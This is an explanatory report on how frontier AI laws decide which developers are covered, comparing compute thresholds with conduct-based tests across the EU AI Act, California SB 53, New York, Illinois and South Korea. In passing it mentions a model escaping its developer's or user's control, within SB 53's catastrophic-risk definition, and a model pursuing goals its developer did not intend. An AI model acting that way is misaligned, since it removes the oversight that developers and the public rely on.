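# Fixed Thresholds and Conduct-Based Triggers in Frontier AI Regulation

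## What a regulatory trigger is and the two ways to build one

Frontier AI regulation places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers worry mainly about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Most AI models pose no such danger, so these laws need a test to determine which models and companies they cover. This test is called a regulatory trigger, and legal consequences follow when a model or company meets it.

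Hugging Face's public library held more than 2 million AI models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts only 95 notable models for the same year. It uses a list that the research group Epoch AI keeps of models with record results, historical importance or many citations. OpenAI released 19 of the 95, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The models that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe are probably fewer still, and a regulator has to say which they are before anyone can comply. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, without a clear definition some companies would follow rules that do not apply to them, out of caution, and others would break rules they did not know applied to them.

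### Scope, duties and intervention

A frontier AI law has to define three things. The scope trigger determines whether the law's duties apply to a model or developer. The duties are what a covered developer must do, such as reporting a large training run, testing the model for dangerous abilities, and publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The intervention trigger determines when an authority may act against a developer already covered by the law, for example by halting a release.

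Regulators can use a numerical threshold to decide whom to watch (scope) or when to act (intervention), as two older US laws show. A bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important, so the Federal Reserve supervises it more closely, even though the bank has done nothing wrong by growing that large. Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead, and a toy over the limit breaks the law however careful its maker was. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, gives both examples.

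Lines like these are per se thresholds, a term from competition and drink-driving law. A per se threshold is a fixed, measurable line that settles a legal question without inquiry into conduct or actual danger. The alternative is a conduct-based assessment, a judgement of what a developer did or failed to do, measured against a standard such as reasonable care.

Both fixed thresholds and conduct-based triggers can determine whom a law covers or when an authority may act. A law could cover every model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or every developer of general-purpose models except those that show they handle their models responsibly. A power to halt a release could depend on the model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, or on a finding that the developer's own testing was careless. Someone can therefore consistently favour a fixed threshold for scope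 and still want a judgement of conduct before an authority halts anything.

### Rules, standards and what each costs

Legal theorists have long described this choice as one between rules and standards. A rule fixes its content in advance, while a standard leaves the content for someone to judge afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive reasonably" is a standard. Under the speed limit, a driver can check her speedometer and a police officer can use a radar gun to tell whether she is complying. Under the standard, both must weigh the rain, the traffic and the state of the brakes. They may disagree, and a court may settle the matter months later. The speed limit is clearer but sometimes wrong, because some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous, a point that the Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes from the legal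 philosopher Frederick Schauer.

A per se threshold is a rule, and reasonable care is a standard. But the distinction between thresholds and conduct-based triggers only loosely matches the one between rules and standards, because a law can also regulate conduct by rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle that frontier systems should be safe and secure with a requirement to test them for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Both concern what the developer does, but the requirement is more specific. One law can impose duties at different levels of specificity.

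The best-known account of when to prefer a rule or a standard is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which compares the economic costs of each. A rule typically costs more to create, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer beforehand. A standard costs more to use, because everyone who wants to obey it, and every court that applies it, must work out what it requires. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when people use it often enough for the savings to exceed the extra cost of writing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs 4 million dollars more to write than a standard and saves 20,000 dollars each time somebody applies it. The rule becomes cheaper after 200 cases. A speed limit is worth writing as a rule because millions of drivers use the roads every day, but lawmakers would waste money by working out the details in advance for a kind of accident that happens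 once a decade.

People are also more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, and a standard gets its full content only after they have acted. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule can set different speed limits for each road and vehicle, and a court can apply a standard crudely. Much of the poor fit of a 55-mile-an-hour limit comes from its simplicity, and a more detailed rule would reduce it.

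### Why frontier AI fits the scheme awkwardly

Few companies build frontier models, so the work of writing a good rule is spread over few cases. The facts also change quickly, so lawmakers may have to redo that work repeatedly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cites US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s as a cautionary example. Officials defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, ordinary commercial machines soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement itself became outdated, and the controls did little for several years. Changing a rule through the normal procedure takes a US agency several months to several years.

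Kaplow's reasoning favours standards when only numbers and pace are considered. But high stakes make it more valuable to tell developers beforehand what they must do, because a judgement after a mass-casualty attack, unlike damages after a car crash, comes too late to be of much use. High stakes also make a badly placed line more harmful if it lets a dangerous model through. It is hard to say in general which of these effects is larger. Kaplow's comparison also assumes that everybody knows what compliance costs, whereas AI developers know far more than officials about both costs and risks.

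Schuett and colleagues propose that regulators begin mostly with high-level principles, supervise closely how companies carry them out, build up their own expertise, and then move towards specific rules. This advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are young, regulators have little expertise, and developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that a reader who rejects those assumptions might reasonably want more rules from the start. Their proposal concerns the duties and leaves open how a law should decide who bears them. A fixed line has an advantage for that decision, regardless of the number of cases, because a company can tell early on whether it needs to hire a compliance team.

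### Proxies, over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is, so a fixed threshold has to use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. The standard classroom example is the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's imaginary rule "no vehicles in the park". Suppose the park's managers made the rule only to spare visitors from diesel fumes, one of the purposes that *The Governance Misspecification Problem* considers. "Vehicle" is then a proxy for "source of diesel fumes". The rule is over-inclusive because it covers harmless cases, such as electric cars, and under-inclusive because it misses harmful ones, such as a diesel generator.

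A rule can have both faults at once, as this one does, and moving the line usually reduces one and worsens the other. A proxy can also become less accurate over time. The managers may not have had electric wheelchairs or drones in mind when they put up the sign. People can also work around a proxy once it has consequences for them. US banks must report transactions above 10,000 dollars, and Toner and Fist (2023), in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, recall that many customers responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expected AI developers to become equally inventive in their accounting if strict duties depended on a single number.

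### FLOP, and how big 10^25 is

Most frontier AI laws use training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that went into making a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, while the FLOP per second that chip makers quote measures speed. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's rating corresponds to the car's speed.

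Lawmakers count operations because models trained with more of them tend to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate the total before training starts. There is less agreement on what the total should include. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of general data. The EU's AI Act also counts later stages and the production of synthetic training data.

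The EU sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations, while California, New York and Illinois use 10^26, which is ten times as many. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would take more than 300 years to reach the EU threshold. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would reach 10^26 in about four months. A run of that size cost more than $100 million at 2024 prices.

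Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25, and xAI's Grok-3, from early 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26. By mid-2025 it had found 33 public models above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22. Many of these figures are rough. When a developer discloses little, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. That method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute was known. Epoch AI placed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, and if that estimate is too low by the same factor, the model is above 10^26. The developer knows the true figure, but an outsider may not be able to tell which side of the threshold a model is on.

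The number of cases is small today but may grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP and projects around 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028. Both projections assume that past growth in training compute will continue. If they are right, the number of cases is approaching the point where a carefully researched rule would be worth the effort.

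Probably no one has written such a rule yet. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues that the figures have no strong technical basis, and notes that the US government first adopted 10^26 in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Choosing a round number takes little work, so lawmakers avoided the effort that Kaplow expects of rule-writers, but the number may fit poorly later. If it doesn't change, it will eventually cover models well behind the leaders. Toner and Fist point out that "frontier" can mean either the moving edge of what AI can do or any model above some level of risk, and they prefer the first meaning for regulation. A fixed compute threshold starts out close to that moving edge but gets further from it as AI advances.

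### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Compute is one of several quantities a threshold could use, and they sort these quantities into four kinds.

| What the threshold looks at | Possible measure for AI | A line in another field | When the figure is known |
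|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Employees or revenue | US firms with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury logs | At any time |
| The cost of training | Compute or money spent | US clean-air permits for plants emitting 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | Roughly, before training |
| The model | Scores on tests of ability or risk | 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
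| The impact | Number of users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

A training-compute trigger is a cost threshold. A benchmark trigger is a model threshold, since it depends on a model's score on a standard set of tasks. A revenue trigger is based on the developer. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have set a threshold of 100 million dollars in training expense, which, unlike revenue, is a cost threshold like compute.

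The Joint California Policy Working Group recommends choosing the kind of trigger that fits the law's purpose. It says a law should use company size if the aim is to spare start-ups, and test for a dangerous skill if the aim is to prevent its misuse. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, praised an earlier draft for recognising that different policies need different criteria, since a law on algorithmic discrimination, for example, concerns different systems and companies.

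Practical constraints also affect the choice of trigger. An impact threshold cannot support a duty to handle training data in a certain way, because the developer would learn only after release that the law covers it. Outsiders can repeat a test on a finished model, but they may need access to records of the machines to check a compute figure. Without verification, companies may decide for themselves that a law does not cover them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI policy as a warning of how widespread this can become.

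All four kinds measure how large, expensive, capable or popular something is, not whether the developer tests its models honestly or guards them well. A law can still take conduct into account through the way it combines its tests. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a compute line as a filter that leads to closer examination, which leaves room for judgement at the next stage. Adding a second fixed line only changes how many models the law covers, without anyone examining behaviour. The law covers more models if crossing either line is enough and fewer if they must cross both.

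Toner and Fist describe a bolder arrangement, in which the law covers many companies by default and lets them earn an exemption through their conduct. Their model is the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which exposes a wide range of online companies to liability for copyright infringement but shields those that behave responsibly, for instance by taking down infringing material after a complaint. A frontier AI law built this way could use a simple threshold to decide which developers it covers at first, then exempt those that behave responsibly.

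## How current laws decide which developers and models are covered

The EU and California both use a training-compute threshold to decide which developers take on special duties. Neither has adopted Toner and Fist's idea of exempting developers that behave responsibly. In the EU, a developer can argue that its model should not be covered even though it exceeds the threshold, and officials can cover a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. California allows none of this without new legislation. New York and Illinois use the same threshold as California.

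### The EU's presumption at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. The lower tier covers models that can competently do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two indications that a model belongs there: it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. These are not conclusive. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech is not covered, because it does only one task. The Act calls a company that puts a model on the EU market a "provider". Providers in the lower tier must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

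The upper tier covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks they create, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements in the lower tier, but not if their models fall in the upper tier.

In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, *Article 51* places a model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to judge, the article treats a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as having them unless the provider proves otherwise, which lawyers call a rebuttable presumption.

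The test behind the presumption is whether a model is among the "most advanced". The Commission does not tie that term to a fixed level of ability, and it expects the level to change as models improve. If the threshold stays at 10^25, a growing share of the models above it will not be among the most advanced, and their providers will have good grounds to object.

Under *Article 52*, as described in the same European Commission text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Large training runs require considerable planning and chips allocated in advance, so the Commission expects the provider to estimate total compute before the run begins. The notice gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider calculated it. A provider with a lower estimate must keep monitoring, because later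 training can take the same model past the threshold. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after pre-training starts, including updates after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

### Contesting the label, and designation below the line

A provider that wants its model out of the upper tier can submit arguments with its notification, but it bears the burden of proof. Its evidence can include test scores, forecasts of scores, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), training methods and anything else relevant to the model's ability. The Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question and how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 should stand a better chance than one at 9 × 10^25. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts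 the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

In principle, a provider may concede that its model is among the most capable and still argue that the model presents no systemic risk. But the Commission's guidelines rule out arguments based on mitigations, whether in place or planned. Even if a company checked every user's identity and blocked every request for weapons advice, its model would stay in the upper tier. The Commission reasons that such a model still poses the risk and that the mitigations are how the provider manages it. This makes sense for a scope trigger, because the duties include maintaining those mitigations, and an exemption would free the company from maintaining the measures that justified it. Toner and Fist's arrangement would need some way to withdraw the exemption if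 the company's conduct got worse.

The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises on the Act. The criteria are in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Officials weigh the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute (or the cost, time or energy of training), the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered users. They presume a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The capability criterion includes how autonomously a model works and what tools it can use, and either factor can be decisive, according to the European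 Commission's answers to common questions. Of the four kinds of threshold that Bommasani and colleagues describe, the annex covers the cost of training, the model and its impact, and none of its criteria concerns how carefully the provider behaves.

After a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reassess, and it needs new reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission can also designate a model that crosses the threshold without the provider notifying it. The duties then apply from the moment the model crossed, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

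### Counting compute and the one-third rule

*Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, counts all computation intended to enhance a model's capabilities before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a provider generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If it starts from another model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training), the compute used to produce those weights counts too. Under the same guidelines, the provider may leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, generating publicly accessible synthetic data, and training a separate model that scores answers. In distillation, where a new model learns to imitate a larger one, it may also leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

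The provider can estimate its total training compute from its hardware, with the formula C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L the seconds they ran, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed they reached. One model in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. If the chips ran at half that speed on average, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The provider can also estimate the total from the model's design. For most large language models that are dense transformers, it is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

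The Commission's guidelines require a provider's estimate of training compute to be accurate only to within 30%. A provider that reports 0.9 × 10^25 floating-point operations in good faith may have used 1.1 × 10^25, so the 10^25 threshold is less exact in practice than it looks in the statute. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

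The Commission treats a company that further trains somebody else's model as the provider of a new model if the extra training uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a company that uses 0.5 × 10^25 to adapt it takes on no provider duties, while one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 does. Because the original was in the upper tier, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the company must notify the Commission. A company that cannot learn or estimate the original's compute applies a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for an upper-tier original. The rule is relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet this criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

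### Who can move the EU's line, and what the Commission can do above it

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example after algorithms improve. The Commission does this by delegated act, which lets it change details of a law unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also add benchmarks.

Pressure to use this power dates from the Act's first months of application. In July 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). An internal Commission note later listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 and gave work on the systemic-risk criteria lower priority, according to a LexisNexis summary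 of an MLex report (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

In July 2026 the EU amended many parts of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It changed nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so the rules on classification stayed the same, and the consolidated text of that month still has the 10^25 threshold. An easy updating procedure evidently does not ensure that a threshold gets updated. Companies plan around the existing number, and any new one relieves some of them and burdens others.

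The upper-tier duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or recall it from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers technical talks with providers and reserves these powers for cases where talks are not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the duties. Officials decide when to intervene by judging whether a provider is managing its risks well enough, with no further compute threshold, so the intervention trigger in the EU depends mainly on conduct.

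### California's line and the power to update it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the enacted text in the AGORA policy database, defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute, so the law can apply from the first day of a training run. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

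SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal or designation procedures. A developer above the compute threshold cannot avoid coverage by arguing that its model is harmless, and officials cannot extend coverage to a dangerous model below the threshold. SB 53 also lacks the EU's one-third rule for modified models. A company that lightly adapts another firm's frontier model appears not to be covered, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute the company itself used or intends to use.

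Large frontier developers have the heavier duties. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework covers security, governance, the use of outside assessors and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which each company sets for itself. The developer must review the framework every year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries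 of the risks from using its models internally.

Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Like large developers, they must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

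An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General keep the bill's scope current by issuing regulations that adjusted the definition of a covered developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that the legislature removed this power in early September 2025, along with several other provisions to which opponents objected. The legislature also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

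In place of the Attorney General's power, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can act on the department's recommendations. The department must consider definitions in federal law and international standards, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Most of these criteria favour a compute threshold over benchmark scores or a judgement about conduct, although outsiders cannot easily verify compute.

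The legislators acknowledge in the act's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq, both laws use California's 10^26 threshold, and Illinois also uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. The briefing also says the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the company is based.

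| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Independent audits | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers |

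The laws differ in substance mainly on audits. New York's bill at first required outside assessment, but legislators dropped the requirement after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Illinois kept it. From January 2028, a large frontier developer there must hire an auditor with whom it shares no financial interest, publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, and give state officials the full report on request. The same kind of threshold therefore subjects a company to quite different degrees of scrutiny depending on the state.

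Congress has not passed a comparable law. A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and gave the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models the scheme covers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can revise it without a new act of parliament. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP. An operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life if the system crosses this threshold, uses the most advanced technology and carries a risk of serious, widespread effects on life, safety or basic rights. South Korea thus makes a judgement about danger part of the test for coverage, while the EU leaves it to providers to raise that question after a model has met its threshold.

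### Fixed lines for scope, conduct for duties

Lawmakers in these places agree more about what a covered developer must do than about who is covered. A CSIS comparison covers state bills, the EU's code of practice and voluntary industry commitments. All of them require or promise a safety framework, its publication in some form, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. But the EU's rules cover more models and a wider range of harms than any of the state laws.

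Current laws mostly use a numerical threshold to decide whom they cover, but the duties they impose mostly concern conduct. Every duty in the EU's upper tier, and nearly every one in California's, covers how a developer tests, documents, secures or reports. Yet conduct hardly affects whether the law applies. Under SB 53, a careless developer at 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties, while a careful one at 1.1 × 10^26 has all the duties of its tier. EU officials can use judgement in some cases, through rebuttal and designation, but they assess the model's capabilities and reach rather than the developer's conduct.

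One practical reason for this division is that lawmakers want the duties to begin before or during training, when a developer can estimate its compute but has done little that anyone could assess. Another is that a regulator knows little about how a company behaves until the duties require it to publish a framework or report incidents.

John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an overview of the three state laws, that mandated transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules. That is a good argument for flexible duties, but the compute threshold that determines which developers have those duties is itself a prescriptive rule. If the threshold becomes outdated, developers below it still have no frontier duties, however well lawmakers designed them.

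### One developer under both laws

Suppose a company called Alder plans a new language model in early 2027, for release in Europe and the United States. It had $450 million in revenue in 2026. It expects to use 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data and 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.

In the EU all of this counts, so the total is 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold. Alder knows the figure before training starts and has two weeks to notify the Commission. It could argue that the model will not be among the most advanced and attach forecasts of its test scores, but its case would be weak so far above the threshold, and it would have to comply with the upper-tier duties while the Commission considered the objection. Its plan to screen users and filter dangerous requests would not remove the model from the upper tier, though Alder could use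 those measures to meet its duty to reduce risks.

In California the total is 8 × 10^25, or 9 × 10^25 if the synthetic data counts. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, but whether it counts makes no difference yet because both figures are below the 10^26 threshold. Alder is therefore not a frontier developer, and SB 53 places no duties on it.

Six months after release, Alder plans to improve the model with another 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Little changes in the EU, where this is still the same model and Alder must keep its risk assessment up to date. In California, the total is now either 9.5 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26, and whether the law covers Alder depends on the open question about synthetic data. A cautious lawyer would advise Alder to assume it is covered. Alder would then publish the short report when it releases the improved version and report any critical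 safety incident within 15 days.

Alder's revenue for 2027 is $600 million. If Alder is a frontier developer, it counts as a large one from January 2028. It must then write, publish and follow a full frontier AI framework, even though neither the model nor how Alder handles it has changed since December.

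## The case for a training-compute threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that a regulator can examine only a small share of the models that companies release, and that training compute is currently the best way to choose that share. They do not think that a model suddenly becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the fullest version of the argument, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter) presents it for lawyers. Lennart Heim co-wrote both, along with a 2025 study for the EU, so much of the academic case comes from a small group of people who mostly agree with one another.

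The case also has supporters outside that group. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether the law should regulate systems by their actual risks instead of their cost and compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from the following month, replies to him and to the academics who had made the same point. Samuel Hammond also supports thresholds, although he calls most proposed AI regulation ill-conceived or premature in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-five theses on AI*. He accepts compute thresholds as a temporary way to pick out the leading labs for safety testing and disclosure, because he thinks no other form of oversight is as light or as well targeted.

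### How compute relates to danger

A language model trains by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text, and its "loss" measures how wrong the predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute, provided they also add data and parameters in the right proportions. These regularities are called scaling laws. A model with lower loss usually does better on practical tasks too, though this improvement is less smooth. A more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. People also rely on it more, so its failures affect more of them.

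Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. As a hypothetical example, if each correlation were 0.8, and each step depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A regulator could reasonably use a measure like that to decide which models to look at, but it would be a poor basis for banning one.

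The argument can hold even if abilities improve suddenly. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. Pistillo and colleagues describe similar jumps on other tasks and at other scales. If dangerous abilities arrive in the same way, they are most likely to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, possibly before anyone thinks to test for them. Some researchers argue that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show gradual progress. Pistillo and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

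Transformer also notes that, as of 2024, the leading language models had always been the ones trained with the most compute, and that they came in waves. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly equal abilities and took similar amounts of compute to train. A compute threshold set between one wave and the next would therefore cover the whole new wave and very little else.

Specialised models are the clearest exception. Researchers made MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. Models like this need far less compute than a frontier language model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, tried to cover some of them with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.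 Heim and Koessler are unsure that such thresholds make sense, because biological design tools take roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many laboratories could exceed a threshold low enough to cover them. There is also little evidence on how these tools improve with scale. Heim and Koessler would leave part of the problem to other laws.

### How developers count the operations

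Compute is a single number, and a developer can work it out cheaply with either of the European Commission's two formulas. For the hardware formula, suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 60 days, which is 5.184 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40% of that speed on average. The total is

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the line in the US state laws. If the chips had averaged 38% instead, the total would have been about 9.85 × 10^25, just under it. The developer can measure that percentage during the run but can only forecast it beforehand.

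The other method starts from the size of the model and its training data. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the total is

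6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

A model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations is below a threshold of 10^26. If the developer gives it further training that uses 5% as much compute as the original run, the total reaches 1.008 × 10^26. Whether the law covers the developer then depends on whether it counts the later training.

Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of data. In the European Commission's sample calculations, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, while a model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^23. The simple formula would overstate the compute of a "mixture of experts" model if it used the full parameter count, because such a model uses only some of its parameters for any given token.

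The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends common conventions for counting compute. Every operation counts the same, whatever its numerical precision. Developers leave out versions of the model that they discard and operations that they repeat only to save memory. The hardware method includes those repeated operations because the chips are busy performing them, so it can give a higher total than the size method for the same run. The Forum prefers the size method for precision and accepts the hardware method for a first estimate. It also allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. In the example above, a developer with a true total of 1.008 × 10^26 could approximate it as 9.6 × 10^25 and stay within that tolerance. Compute is easier to count than most things a regulator might care about, but when a total is close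 to the threshold, the counting conventions can determine whether it crosses.

### Whether later training should count

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, unlike the EU and California. They point out that scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute, so there is no comparable evidence for a total that includes other compute. Later training also used little compute when they wrote, usually around 1% of the pre-training amount and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. And many companies adapt the same model many times, so counting that compute would require regulators to recalculate the total repeatedly.

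Training done after pre-training uses little compute but can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in pre-training compute would. Heim and Koessler suggest allowing for this when setting the threshold. A regulator could determine what finished products can do at a given level of pre-training compute, then set the threshold perhaps ten times lower, as a safety margin in case techniques improve.

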